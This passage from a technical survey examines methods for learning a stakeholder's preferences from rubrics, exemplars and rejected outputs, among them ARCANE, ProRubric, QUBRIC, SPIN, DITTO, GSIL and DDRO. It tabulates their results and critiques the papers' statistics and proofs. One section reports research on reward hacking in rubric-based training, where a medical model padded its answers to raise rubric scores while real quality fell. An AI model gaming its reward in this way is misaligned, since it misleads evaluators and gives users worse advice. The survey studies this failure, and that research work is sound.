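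The manager was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the worker was GPT-5. Masters and colleagues measured the average true utility when the worker produced one output per task and when it produced eight. They also measured how well each system's rubric ranked that system's eight outputs.

| Rubric | One output | Best of eight | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| Untrained manager, no conversation | – | – | 0.800 |
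| Supervised manager | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.810 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.872 |
| Gold rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 | – |

With eight outputs to choose from, the trained manager closed about 70% of the gap between no rubric and the gold rubric. The learned rubric raised utility by 0.04 with a single output, and going from one output to eight added another 0.12.

The paper is unclear about how the best output was chosen. The main text describes the learned rubric as ranking the eight outputs, while an appendix gives the primary measure as the highest true utility among them. If the appendix is right, the best output was chosen by true utility, and the best-of-eight column provides little evidence of how well the rubric scores outputs.

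The evidence that reinforcement learning improved the manager is weaker than the averages suggest. After reinforcement learning, the manager did better than the supervised one on 22 tasks, worse on 19, and tied on three. The reported test, which also accounts for the size of each difference, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.018. The gain therefore depends on its wins being larger than its losses. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Masters and colleagues give a mean improvement per task of 0.044, but the two managers' means, 0.6817 and 0.7460, differ by 0.064. Over the same 44 tasks, these two figures should be equal. Leaving out the ties would not explain the discrepancy, because it would make the mean improvement larger.

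Ranking agreement is the more interesting result, because the reinforcement stage doesn't train for it directly. The measure, NDCG, divides each output's true utility by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides that total by the total for the perfect order. A perfect order scores 1, but a bad one can still score well above 0. For eight outputs with utilities evenly spaced from 0.5 to 0.9, the reverse of the right order would score 0.87, and a random order would average 0.93. A value of 0.872 therefore means little without the score of a random order on the same outputs, which Masters and colleagues don't report. The rise from 0.810 is better evidence, although each system ranked a different set of outputs.

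The improvement also varied by type of work. Agreement rose by 11.5% on communication tasks and 12.5% on legal and compliance tasks, barely changed on data analysis, and fell by 8.1% on operational tasks. Masters and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps most where quality has many aspects that are hard to specify in advance.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Masters and colleagues worry that the manager could learn criteria that correlate with high utility but don't cause it. For instance, if the firm's best reports came from quarters with large currency movements, "discusses exchange rates" would look like a good criterion. They suggest adding penalties based on causality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses a related remedy, training reward models on pairs of answers that differ in only one causal attribute. This method requires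 the trainer to know beforehand which attributes are causal.

Even relevant criteria can mislead when a weighted sum combines them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) demonstrates this for medical advice. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on answers that a language model scored against rubrics. Coverage, the score on case-specific criteria of the kind used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But appropriateness, the score on criteria that practising doctors wrote and that training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two other language models, which compared the answers without any rubric, preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs.

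One prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The trained model's 10,900-character reply failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

The explanation given is that a weighted sum awards a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A model that cannot reliably make the key decision can earn the same points by adding easy advice. An experiment on the untrained model's answers to 300 cases supports this. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it.

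*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a similar reversal. Three strong language models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with a rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without one. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics leave out too much. In their data, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including certain content, and only 8.6% went to checking that content was true or penalising what should not be there. Rubric writers can easily list what an answer should include, but they can't list every way it could be misleading or bloated.

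*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames the sum. Its proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it holds. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its credit. Without the failure clauses, the score is

R = Σₖ Wₖ × ( 1 if every criterion in group k holds, otherwise 0 ) / Σₖ Wₖ

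where Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k. If the three stages of the healthcare rubric above were the groups, the report with the wrong revenue totals would lose all 50 verification points and score 0.50. The report that fails only on quality would still score 0.75, so the order would now be right. The price is that a report with poor formatting and no other fault would drop from 0.95 to 0.75.

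| Training (4-billion-parameter model) | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, so summing the individual scores must cause part of the damage. Length accounts for little of it. But ProRubric still ends 17 points below the untrained model, partly because it adds its group scores together, so extra material still raises the total. Giving the whole list one overall mark does equally well, which suggests that the main benefit comes from not scoring each criterion alone. Some of the remaining loss could come from what the criteria leave out, which is the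 explanation Mahmoud and colleagues favour.

For a stakeholder with exemplars, another result from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may matter more. Supervised fine-tuning on released answers from the same rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the untrained model and every rubric-trained one. It also raised the score on HealthBench, the source of both sets of criteria, about as much as ProRubric did. However, it did more harm elsewhere, and an 8-billion-parameter model lost 12 points on a graduate-level science test.

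ARCANE may be less prone to this problem, because choosing among eight outputs optimizes against a rubric much less than 300 training steps do. But its evaluation could not have detected the problem, because the same gold rubric supplies the training returns and measures success.

### Writing criteria by contrast

ARCANE gets its criteria by asking questions. Criteria can also come from comparing a good output with a worse one, which is a group-wise contrast carried out in words. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, do this with responses from stronger "teacher" models and from the model they are training. A language model writes the rubric for each prompt in four steps:

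1. It turns the prompt's explicit requirements into criteria.
2. It finds content that the teacher's response has and the trained model's response lacks.
3. It notes what the two responses share.
4. It splits broad criteria into single checks.

Essential criteria get a weight of 3 and optional ones a weight of 1. Each criterion should contain the knowledge needed to apply it. "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" is better than "gives a scientifically accurate explanation", because the judge only has to check for that explanation. These criteria carry 70% of the weight in the reward, and general ones, such as safety and factual accuracy, carry the other 30%.

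Zhang and colleagues also rewrite vague prompts into specific scenarios, because no short list of criteria can cover every good answer to "explain machine learning". They then keep only prompts on which the model initially passes 20% to 50% of the checks. Training on these prompts raised the score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, from 71.0 to 76.5. Rubric-based training on the original prompts scored 68.6, so the gain doesn't come from rubrics alone. The average on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 62.7, based on single runs, but compliance with strict formatting instructions fell slightly.

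The firm could use its analyst's report in place of the teacher's response, but with a single comparison, every difference counts in the report's favor. If the report is of type A and the model's output is of type B, the rubric will include a criterion for opening with the conclusion, although the firm also wants B three times in ten. Exemplars of type B would offset this in the contrastive loss, but nothing offsets it in a rubric written from one pair. The second step also identifies only what the model left out, so it mostly produces the kind of criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues connect with longer and less accurate answers.

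QUBRIC's rubrics stay fixed while the model changes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria during training by comparing the model's current responses with those of an earlier version. They also prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum and the rubric contains only some of its terms, the error in the expected policy gradient is at most the total weight of the missing terms times a factor that depends only on the policy. Adding missing criteria therefore tightens the bound. In their method, though, a language model selects which differences become criteria, without input from the stakeholder.

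A firm may also have drafts with the partners' comments in the margins, which record objections that finished reports don't contain. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) infers a rubric from such comments, uses it to predict the comments on other passages, and revises it where the predictions fail. Across nine tasks, the average match with the real or reference comments rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.93 with one.

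Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, come closest to the firm's situation, because their method, PARL, infers a person's rubric only from texts that the person wrote. A language model proposes criteria from some of these texts and discards any that too few of them satisfy. Reinforcement learning then trains it to write criteria that give a held-out text y a higher score S than each competing model output y′. The reward is based on the product

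Π σ( κ [ S(y) − S(y′) ] )

taken over the competing outputs, where σ is the logistic function and κ sets how sharply the reward responds to the margin. Because the language model learns this skill from many people's texts, a new person needs to supply only a few of their own.

With the strict setting that Qiu and colleagues suggest, a criterion is kept only if every text used to write the rubric satisfies it. Suppose four of the firm's reports were used. "Opens with the conclusion" would be kept only if all four were of type A, and a feature that the firm wants in four of every five reports would be kept with a probability of 0.8^4, or 41%. The resulting rubric describes what the four reports have in common but not how often the firm wants each kind of report.

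## Using the model's own outputs as the alternatives

Four methods from 2024 and 2025 need only exemplars from the stakeholder, because the model generates the negatives. They differ mainly in which version of the model generates the negatives and whether a separate network learns the score.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN. It starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on the exemplars, then repeats three steps:

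1. The current model, π_t, writes an output y′ for each prompt that has an exemplar y.
2. The trainer fits a new model, π, to separate the exemplars from these outputs.
3. The new model becomes the current one.

The loss in the second step is the average of

ℓ( λ ln [ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] − λ ln [ π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ] ), where ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m))

This is the group-wise contrast with two candidates and λ in place of β. Chen and colleagues chose this logistic loss over a linear one because a linear loss can fall without limit as the model's outputs become less likely.

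Suppose the current model equals the ideal policy. The exemplar and the output then come from the same distribution, so for any new policy, a margin of m between them is as likely as a margin of −m. Because ℓ is convex, the average of ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) is at least ℓ(0), which is ln 2, or about 0.693. An unchanged model has exactly this loss, so no new policy can do better and training stops. If the current model differs from the ideal policy, the expected first step is a fine-tuning step multiplied by λ/2, so the loss can still fall if the model class allows it.

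This shows that training would stop at the ideal policy, but not that it gets there. The best new policy is proportional to π_t (p/π_t)^(1/λ), and Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the process converges. However, each fully trained iteration multiplies the logarithm of π_t/p by 1 − 1/λ, apart from a constant, so the gap shrinks only if λ is above 0.5. With λ = 2 in the four-reply example, the probability of A goes from 0.61 to 0.56 to 0.53 over three iterations, approaching the ideal 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the policy writes B 98% of the time after the first iteration, almost always writes A after the second, and almost always writes B again after the third.

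Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in every iteration except the last, where they used 5. Their training was too short to reach these optima, which probably kept it stable. From the second iteration onwards, they reused the previous iteration's outputs as half of the negatives. Even if the model matched the ideal policy, training would still push it to separate the exemplars from those older outputs, so the stopping argument doesn't strictly cover their experiment.

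The experiment used 50,000 prompts and a version of Mistral 7B. The exemplars were answers from an OpenAI model, so the "stakeholder" was another language model. Over four iterations, the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2. Another round of supervised fine-tuning instead lowered the average to 57.2, while DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4 reached 61.3. Most of SPIN's gain came from the tests of school mathematics and common falsehoods. All six tests measure correctness, so they give only indirect evidence that the model moved closer to the exemplars' distribution.

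### Why a small folder breaks the stopping argument

With few exemplars, the trainer compares the model with the exemplars in the folder instead of with the ideal policy. Training could then distinguish the model's outputs from the exemplars even if the model matched the ideal policy. If the five exemplars for a prompt were three A's and two B's, training would lower the score of C because it is missing from the exemplars, just as fine-tuning does.

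The problem is worse for real texts, because a model almost never writes an exemplar word for word. Suppose training makes each of the five reports e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely and leaves everything else nearly unchanged. With λ = 0.1, the margin is then 1 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313. If a report's probability was e^−200 before, it is e^−190 now, so the model will still never write it, and its other reports are no better. The loss has fallen only because the model has begun to memorise the five reports. If training continued, the model's outputs would remain distinguishable from the exemplars until it did nothing but recite them.

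### DITTO: a ranking built from a handful of exemplars

DITTO is the method that Shaikh and colleagues designed for learning from one person's few examples. They first presented it in June 2024 under the title "Show, Don't Tell". Training begins with a short period of supervised fine-tuning, which stops before the model has fully memorised the exemplars. The resulting model becomes the reference policy and stays fixed. The current model then writes ten outputs for each exemplar's prompt, and DPO trains it on comparisons drawn from this ranking:

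exemplars ≥ current model's outputs ≥ previous checkpoint's outputs ≥ … ≥ first checkpoint's outputs

Of the comparisons, 70% rank an exemplar above a current output, 20% rank an exemplar above an older output, and 10% rank an output from a later checkpoint (a version of the model saved earlier in training) above one from an earlier checkpoint. The model writes new outputs every ten training steps, for 40 steps in total.

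The main tests used seven texts from each of 20 authors, ten who wrote emails and blog posts and ten who wrote news articles. DITTO trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B for each author, and GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was closer to the author's real writing. In another study, 16 people, many of them PhD students, each supplied four emails, usually by editing a GPT-4 draft. Each then made 20 blind comparisons between outputs for two new email tasks.

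| Method | Emails and blogs | News | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | – |
| GPT-4 with the exemplars in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user refined | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

Each figure is a win rate averaged over all the other methods in that test, so 50% is average. In the user study, DITTO's win rate was 13 points higher than fine-tuning's. This study is the closest evidence to the firm's situation because the people who wrote the exemplars also judged the outputs. On emails and blogs, DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with exemplars in its prompt was not statistically significant.

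Shaikh and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using the emails and blogs.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between checkpoints | 68.1% |
| No comparisons with older outputs | 63.6% |
| All negatives sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference policy updated each iteration, as in SPIN | 45.8% |

Ranking later checkpoints above earlier ones adds two points, less than the standard error of DITTO's average in the main test. Fresh negatives and a fixed reference have much larger effects.

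The result for the fixed reference is surprising, because SPIN's argument for why training stops depends on updating the reference. If DITTO's current model matched the ideal policy, new comparisons between exemplars and its own outputs would pull it back towards the fixed reference. With seven exemplars, though, memorisation is the greater danger, and a fixed reference limits it. DITTO multiplies log-ratios by 0.05, so once an exemplar has gained 40 nats relative to an output, the margin is 2 and the push on that pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Updating the reference resets the margin to zero and the push to 0.5, so training keeps raising the probability of the same few texts at full strength. This fits Shaikh and colleagues' suspicion that updating the reference causes overfitting.

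The DITTO paper also proves that the method can outperform the person who wrote the exemplars under certain conditions. But it defines the expert as the policy with the highest expected reward, and no model can beat that on average. If the analyst's reports are the best possible, ranking them above the model's outputs is justified on average, and the model cannot surpass her. If they aren't, the model might surpass her, but then some of its outputs may deserve to rank above hers.

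### GSIL: from reverse KL to a classifier

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, start from reverse KL, which they prefer because it concentrates the model on high-quality outputs. Their method, GSIL, avoids the unknown p(y) in three steps. First, they rewrite the objective using the current model π_t, so that minimising KL(π ‖ p) becomes maximising

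E_π[ ln ( p(y)/π_t(y) ) ] − KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the usual reward with a KL penalty, where the reward is a log density ratio. The second step estimates that ratio with a binary classifier that labels outputs as exemplars or samples from π_t. The third replaces the classifier's score with one computed from the policy:

f(y) = β ln [ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] + γ

where γ adjusts the weight given to the exemplars. The trainer then fits π directly by minimising the classifier's loss, the average of −ln σ(f) over exemplars plus the average of −ln(1 − σ(f)) over the model's outputs, where σ is the logistic function. No reinforcement learning is necessary, and the model can write all its outputs before training begins.

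The final loss is the one-at-a-time contrast described earlier. With β = 1 and γ = 0, its optimum is the ideal policy, which also minimises reverse KL. Away from the optimum, lowering the loss is not the same as lowering reverse KL. As with the softmax contrast, training with GSIL starts in the same direction as fine-tuning, which reduces forward KL. The derivation therefore does not establish the concentrating behaviour that Xiao and colleagues attribute to GSIL.

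GSIL does have an advantage over SPIN at small values of β. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0, its best policy for the four replies gives A a probability of 0.17, B 0.55 and C 0.28. This policy is 0.28 nats of forward KL from the ideal. A single fully trained SPIN iteration with λ = 0.1 ends 4.49 nats away, because its loss doesn't limit how far A's own score can fall.

In the experiments too, SPIN training made the exemplars less likely than they had been under the starting model, the same decline that earlier work found with DPO, while GSIL made them more likely. On a 7-billion-parameter model, GSIL with the logistic loss scored 6.89 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.47 for SPIN and 6.25 for supervised fine-tuning. It also scored 36.6 on a coding test, compared with 31.7 and 26.8. The exemplars were the preferred answers from a comparison dataset whose answers GPT-4 had evaluated, so some preference information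 had already gone into choosing them.

### Learning an explicit reward from the same comparisons

SPIN, DITTO and GSIL all use the policy as its own scoring function. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train a separate reward model r instead. They look for the reward whose best policy, π_r, makes the exemplars most likely, where π_r is proportional to π_ref exp(r). The gradient for the reward model's parameters is

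average of ∇r over the exemplars − average of ∇r over outputs of π_r

so training raises the reward of exemplars and lowers the reward of what the policy writes. The two averages cancel when the policy matches the ideal.

The algorithm replaces this gradient with the standard pairwise loss, treating each exemplar as preferred and each model output as rejected. It then alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy on it. If both steps ran to their exact optimum, the procedure would not converge, because once the policy matched the ideal one, the best reward would be the same for every output and the next policy would return to π_ref. Short training steps and few rounds avoid this. The experiments on dialogue used two rounds.

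In those experiments, both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B.

| Model | Six-test average | MT-Bench | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.0 | 5.37 | 55.9% |
| SPIN, first iteration | – | 6.16 | 43.8% |
| SPIN, second iteration | 59.8 | 3.29 | 38.9% |
| Explicit reward, first iteration | 61.7 | 6.33 | 68.5% |
| Explicit reward, second iteration | 62.8 | 6.60 | 69.8% |

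Reward accuracy is how often the reward, or the policy's implied score, ranks the better of two answers higher on a public benchmark. The explicit reward clearly does better than the other two, but SPIN collapses in its second iteration, whereas Chen and colleagues reported a gain at the same stage from a different fine-tuned starting model. Overshooting from a small λ could cause such a collapse, but Zeng and colleagues don't test this. Their result shows that SPIN can be fragile, though the size of the collapse may depend on settings.

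They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the smaller model's summaries beat the larger model's 24% of the time after fine-tuning and 33% after training with the learned reward. The larger model had itself been trained on human preferences, so these exemplars also derive indirectly from preference data.

This comparison dates from March 2025 and, like the 2024 experiments, used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Those models are now well behind current systems, so the margins may not hold for models whose first attempts are much better.

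### When the model's output is as good as the exemplar

All four methods count every sampled output as worse than the exemplar. In the four-reply example, 70% of the untrained model's negatives are A, B or C, which are reports the firm would send, and that share rises to 100% if training succeeds.

Suppose this quarter's exemplar is an A and the model writes a B. With λ = 1 and a step size of 1, one SPIN update raises A's softmax score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5.

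| Reply | Ideal policy | Before | After A beats B | After A beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Forward KL | – | 0.468 | 0.619 | 0.406 |

The model was already writing B too rarely, and the update halves B's probability. The forward KL gets worse, but it would improve if the negative were the boilerplate D. Fine-tuning on the same exemplar with the same step size would leave B's probability at 0.07 and the forward KL almost unchanged, at 0.473.

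With many exemplars for the prompt, these errors would cancel, because B would be the exemplar more often than the negative. But the firm has one report per quarter, so for this prompt B can only be a negative. Only reports of type B from other quarters could offset the damage, if the model generalises from them.

Even two reports of type A will differ in their wording. If the model's report is as good as the analyst's, training on the comparison teaches the model whatever happens to distinguish the two, such as how the analyst writes dates. This is useful if the firm wants her exact style and harmful if it doesn't care about style.

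SPIN's theory addresses this because it concerns distributions and never requires an individual output to be bad, but this answer depends on having enough exemplars for the averages to be reliable. Chen and colleagues also report a persistent gap in quality between the exemplars and the model's outputs, but they illustrate it with examples and don't measure how often it occurs. In one example, the model's output gives made-up percentages for how commuters travel in Southampton, while the respondent in the exemplar admits to having no current data.

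Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking holds only on average and may be wrong for particular pairs. They reply that it works well in practice and that their loss is an upper bound on one that compares only average rewards. Even with this bound, training can push down individual good outputs. The win rates are better evidence, but they come from tasks where the model's first attempts were probably far from the author's style. GPT-4 distinguished its own unguided outputs from an author's real writing 98.8% of the time. A model that already wrote acceptable client reports would produce many more wrong comparisons.

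Ranking checkpoints has a similar weakness because it assumes that the model improves with each iteration. DITTO's average win rate dipped slightly at the second iteration before rising, and it fell again after more than six iterations. During those declines, the method was probably ranking worse outputs above better ones.

GSIL keeps the exemplars' probability from falling but still trains the model to make every sampled output less likely, whether good or bad. The most encouraging evidence comes from the explicit reward model, whose accuracy on unrelated comparisons rose by 14 points despite the mislabelled pairs. However, its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about the same as guessing. None of the four papers measures how many of its negatives the stakeholder would have accepted, or what happens to those outputs during training.

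The firm could check this with little work. Five prompts with ten outputs each would give the partners 50 reports to read, and the trainer could drop the ones they would be happy to send. This protects good outputs but changes what can be learned from the contrast. If only boilerplate remains among the negatives, the loss approaches zero as D disappears, whatever the split between A, B and C. The acceptable outputs cause errors when exemplars are few, but they would reveal the right mixture if exemplars were plentiful.

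## Adding outputs the stakeholder would reject

Partners who read a batch of the model's reports can mark the ones they would not send. Those rejected reports are better evidence of what the firm dislikes than the unlabelled outputs that self-play uses as negatives. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO), Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) train on preferred and rejected outputs. These need not be paired, so one prompt can have only a preferred output and another only a rejected one. DDRO aims to make the policy match the distribution the preferred outputs came from.

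### The mixture assumption

Let p⁺ be the distribution of preferred outputs and p⁻ the distribution of rejected ones. Higuchi and Suzuki suppose that the reference policy writes the outputs and that people then label each one. If a share t of the outputs gets the "preferred" label, then

π_ref(y) = t p⁺(y) + (1 − t) p⁻(y)

They also assume that t is the same for every prompt. Dividing by p⁺ and rearranging gives

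p⁻(y) / p⁺(y) = [ π_ref(y)/p⁺(y) − t ] / (1 − t)

A classifier can estimate the ratio on the left from the two sets. On the right, p⁺ is the only unknown distribution. Putting the policy π in its place gives a model of the ratio:

g(y) = [ π_ref(y)/π(y) − t ] / (1 − t)

If g equals the true ratio everywhere, π equals p⁺.

Suppose p⁺ is the firm's ideal policy in the four-reply example. Then t in the mixture can be at most 1/3, because the ideal policy produces B three times as often as the model does. With t = 1/3, the distributions are as follows.

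| Reply | Preferred, p⁺ | Rejected, p⁻ | Reference | p⁻/p⁺ | p⁺/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0.45 | 0.3 | ∞ | 0 |

Half of the rejected set is type A. To produce these sets, the partners would have to reject two of every three type A outputs because the model writes too many of them. Real partners would probably accept any report they were happy to send. They would then accept 70% of the outputs, and DDRO's target would be the reference policy without its boilerplate.

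### The loss and the consistency theorem

The loss is

average of ln(1 + g) over preferred outputs + average of ln(1 + 1/g) over rejected outputs

This is logistic regression, one of a family of losses that all have the same optimum here. The full objective adds a KL penalty, but Higuchi and Suzuki leave it out of the gradient to keep training stable.

A method is statistically consistent if the learned policy converges to the true target as the data grow. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the squared difference between the learned policy's probabilities and those of p⁺, averaged over p⁺, is on average at most

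2(1 − t)² / (t² m² μ) × [ 4Λ (R₊ + R₋) + ε ]

Here m is the smallest non-zero probability under p⁺, μ is the minimum curvature of the function that defines the loss, and Λ limits how steeply the loss can change. R₊ and R₋ measure how well the model class can fit random noise on each set, and usually shrink like one over the square root of the set's size. The last term, ε, is the smallest error any policy in the class can achieve, so it is zero if the class contains p⁺. The theorem has four main conditions:

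- The mixture assumption holds with the same t for every prompt.
- The two sets are independent samples from p⁺ and p⁻.
- For every policy in the class and every output, g stays within a bounded range on which Λ is finite and μ is above zero.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss, with no KL penalty.

The bound is far too loose to estimate how many reports the firm would need. If p⁺ has an entropy of 100 nats, some report has a probability of e^−100 or less, so 1/m² is at least 7 × 10^86. A low error also means little for long texts. If p⁺ gives no single report a probability above one in a million, a policy that never writes any of the preferred reports has an error of at most 10^−12.

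### Preferences that go in a circle

Higuchi and Suzuki object that DPO can converge to the wrong answer when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one partner ranks the replies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, Bradley–Terry needs the preferred reply's utility to exceed the other's by ln 2 in each pair. But the differences in utility between A and B, B and C, and C and A must sum to zero, so the best fit makes them all zero and predicts an even split for every pair, and more comparisons don't correct this.

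Such cycles do occur. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that averaged preferences can be cyclic even when each person's preferences are not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles to different features deciding different comparisons. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), fitting a model that cannot represent cycles distorts the recovered ranking.

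DDRO avoids the problem because it doesn't model comparisons. Its guarantee concerns p⁺, however people arrived at their labels. If the trainer splits the partners' comparisons in this example into winners and losers, and each pair occurs equally often, each reply wins half of its comparisons, so p⁺ is an even split among A, B and C. If the reference policy also writes the three equally often, DDRO and DPO still end at the same policy, because neither a distribution over outputs nor a reward can represent a cycle. Kim and colleagues also train by matching ratios, and *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does so for safety, but both methods need paired comparisons.

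In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) use "consistency" in another sense. They ask whether a low pairwise loss, such as DPO's, guarantees that a model ranks pairs correctly, and prove that it does not for neural networks. In their proof, two outputs are so similar that every scoring function in the class gives them almost equal scores. A function that scores them exactly equally then has almost the lowest possible loss but counts as ranking the pair wrongly. This failure comes from the limits of the model class and can occur even when people's preferences contain no cycles.

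### Why DDRO's training is unstable

For reply D, p⁻/p⁺ is 0.45 divided by zero. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) shows that the largest value of a ratio governs how fast estimates based on it converge, and that this value can be infinite even for two normal distributions. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason DDRO is unstable, since good and bad responses are likely to have different supports.

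With the logistic loss, however, the largest gradients occur where g is close to zero. If r is π/π_ref and t is 0.5, the downward push on a rejected output is r/(2 − r), which falls to zero as D disappears and grows without limit as r approaches 2. When r exceeds 2, g is negative and the loss is undefined. A rejected report of 200 tokens reaches r = 2 if its log-probability rises by an average of just 0.0035 nats per token. Training could easily cause this rise by accident, because rejected reports share phrases with good ones.

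Higuchi and Suzuki saw spikes in the gradient and suppressed them by passing each output's loss through the logarithm of the logistic function. Takahashi and colleagues object that the consistency guarantee does not cover this altered loss. If t = 0.5 and the mixture assumption holds, the altered loss is lowest when r differs from 1 by three times the correct amount, unless r first reaches its limit of 0 or 2. For example, an output that should become 1.2 times as likely as under the reference policy becomes 1.6 times as likely. This calculation fits the experiments of Takahashi and colleagues, who found that DDRO moved the probabilities of both preferred and rejected outputs too far from the reference policy.

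### Bounding the ratio

Takahashi and colleagues' method, RDRO, compares the preferred outputs with the mixture instead of with the rejected outputs alone:

p⁺(y) / π_ref(y) = p⁺(y) / [ t p⁺(y) + (1 − t) p⁻(y) ]

This ratio cannot exceed 1/t, because its denominator contains t p⁺. It is 0 for reply D and 3 for reply B, the maximum when t is 1/3. Yamada and colleagues introduced this "relative" density ratio for comparing distributions in general. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses an equal mixture, so the ratio stays between 0 and 2. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) keeps the ordinary ratio and adds a weight function to the estimator.

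RDRO models the relative ratio as r = π/π_ref. Its loss is

average of [ (1 + t) ln(1 + r) − ln r ] over preferred outputs + (1 − t) × average of ln(1 + r) over rejected outputs

The upward push on a preferred output stops when r reaches 1/t and reverses above that value. The downward push on a rejected output never exceeds 1 − t. For D, where t = 1/3, the downward push starts at 1/3 and falls to zero as D disappears.

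The bounded version still recovers p⁺ exactly, because multiplying the relative ratio by π_ref gives p⁺. Takahashi and colleagues prove a consistency theorem with the same 1/√n rate as DDRO's and a leading factor of 2/(tμ), which doesn't contain the tiny probability m. They conclude that the guarantee is much tighter, but there are two problems with their constants. First, the slope of the logistic loss grows without bound as r approaches zero, which is the correct value for D, so the theorem still needs a model class that keeps r above some positive number. Second, the proof computes the slope bound for ratios but applies it to probabilities, and converting between them means dividing by π_ref(y), which is tiny for any long text.

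Under the mixture assumption, RDRO's loss equals the average of ln(1 + r) over samples from the reference policy plus the average of ln(1 + 1/r) over preferred outputs. This is GSIL's loss at its first iteration with β = 1 and γ = 0, and computing it requires no rejected outputs. A trainer with plenty of exemplars who can sample from the reference policy can therefore reach the same optimum without labels.

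### Results

Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA 7B. They compared DDRO with KTO and BCO, which also learn from unpaired labels, on UF-G, a dataset of separately labelled responses selected for helpfulness. They also used UF-B, a dataset of paired responses, training DPO on the pairs and DDRO on the same responses with the pairing removed.

| Test | Models on which DDRO beat both KTO and BCO | Models on which DDRO beat DPO |
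|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4, one tie |
| AlpacaEval (a model judges the answers) | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

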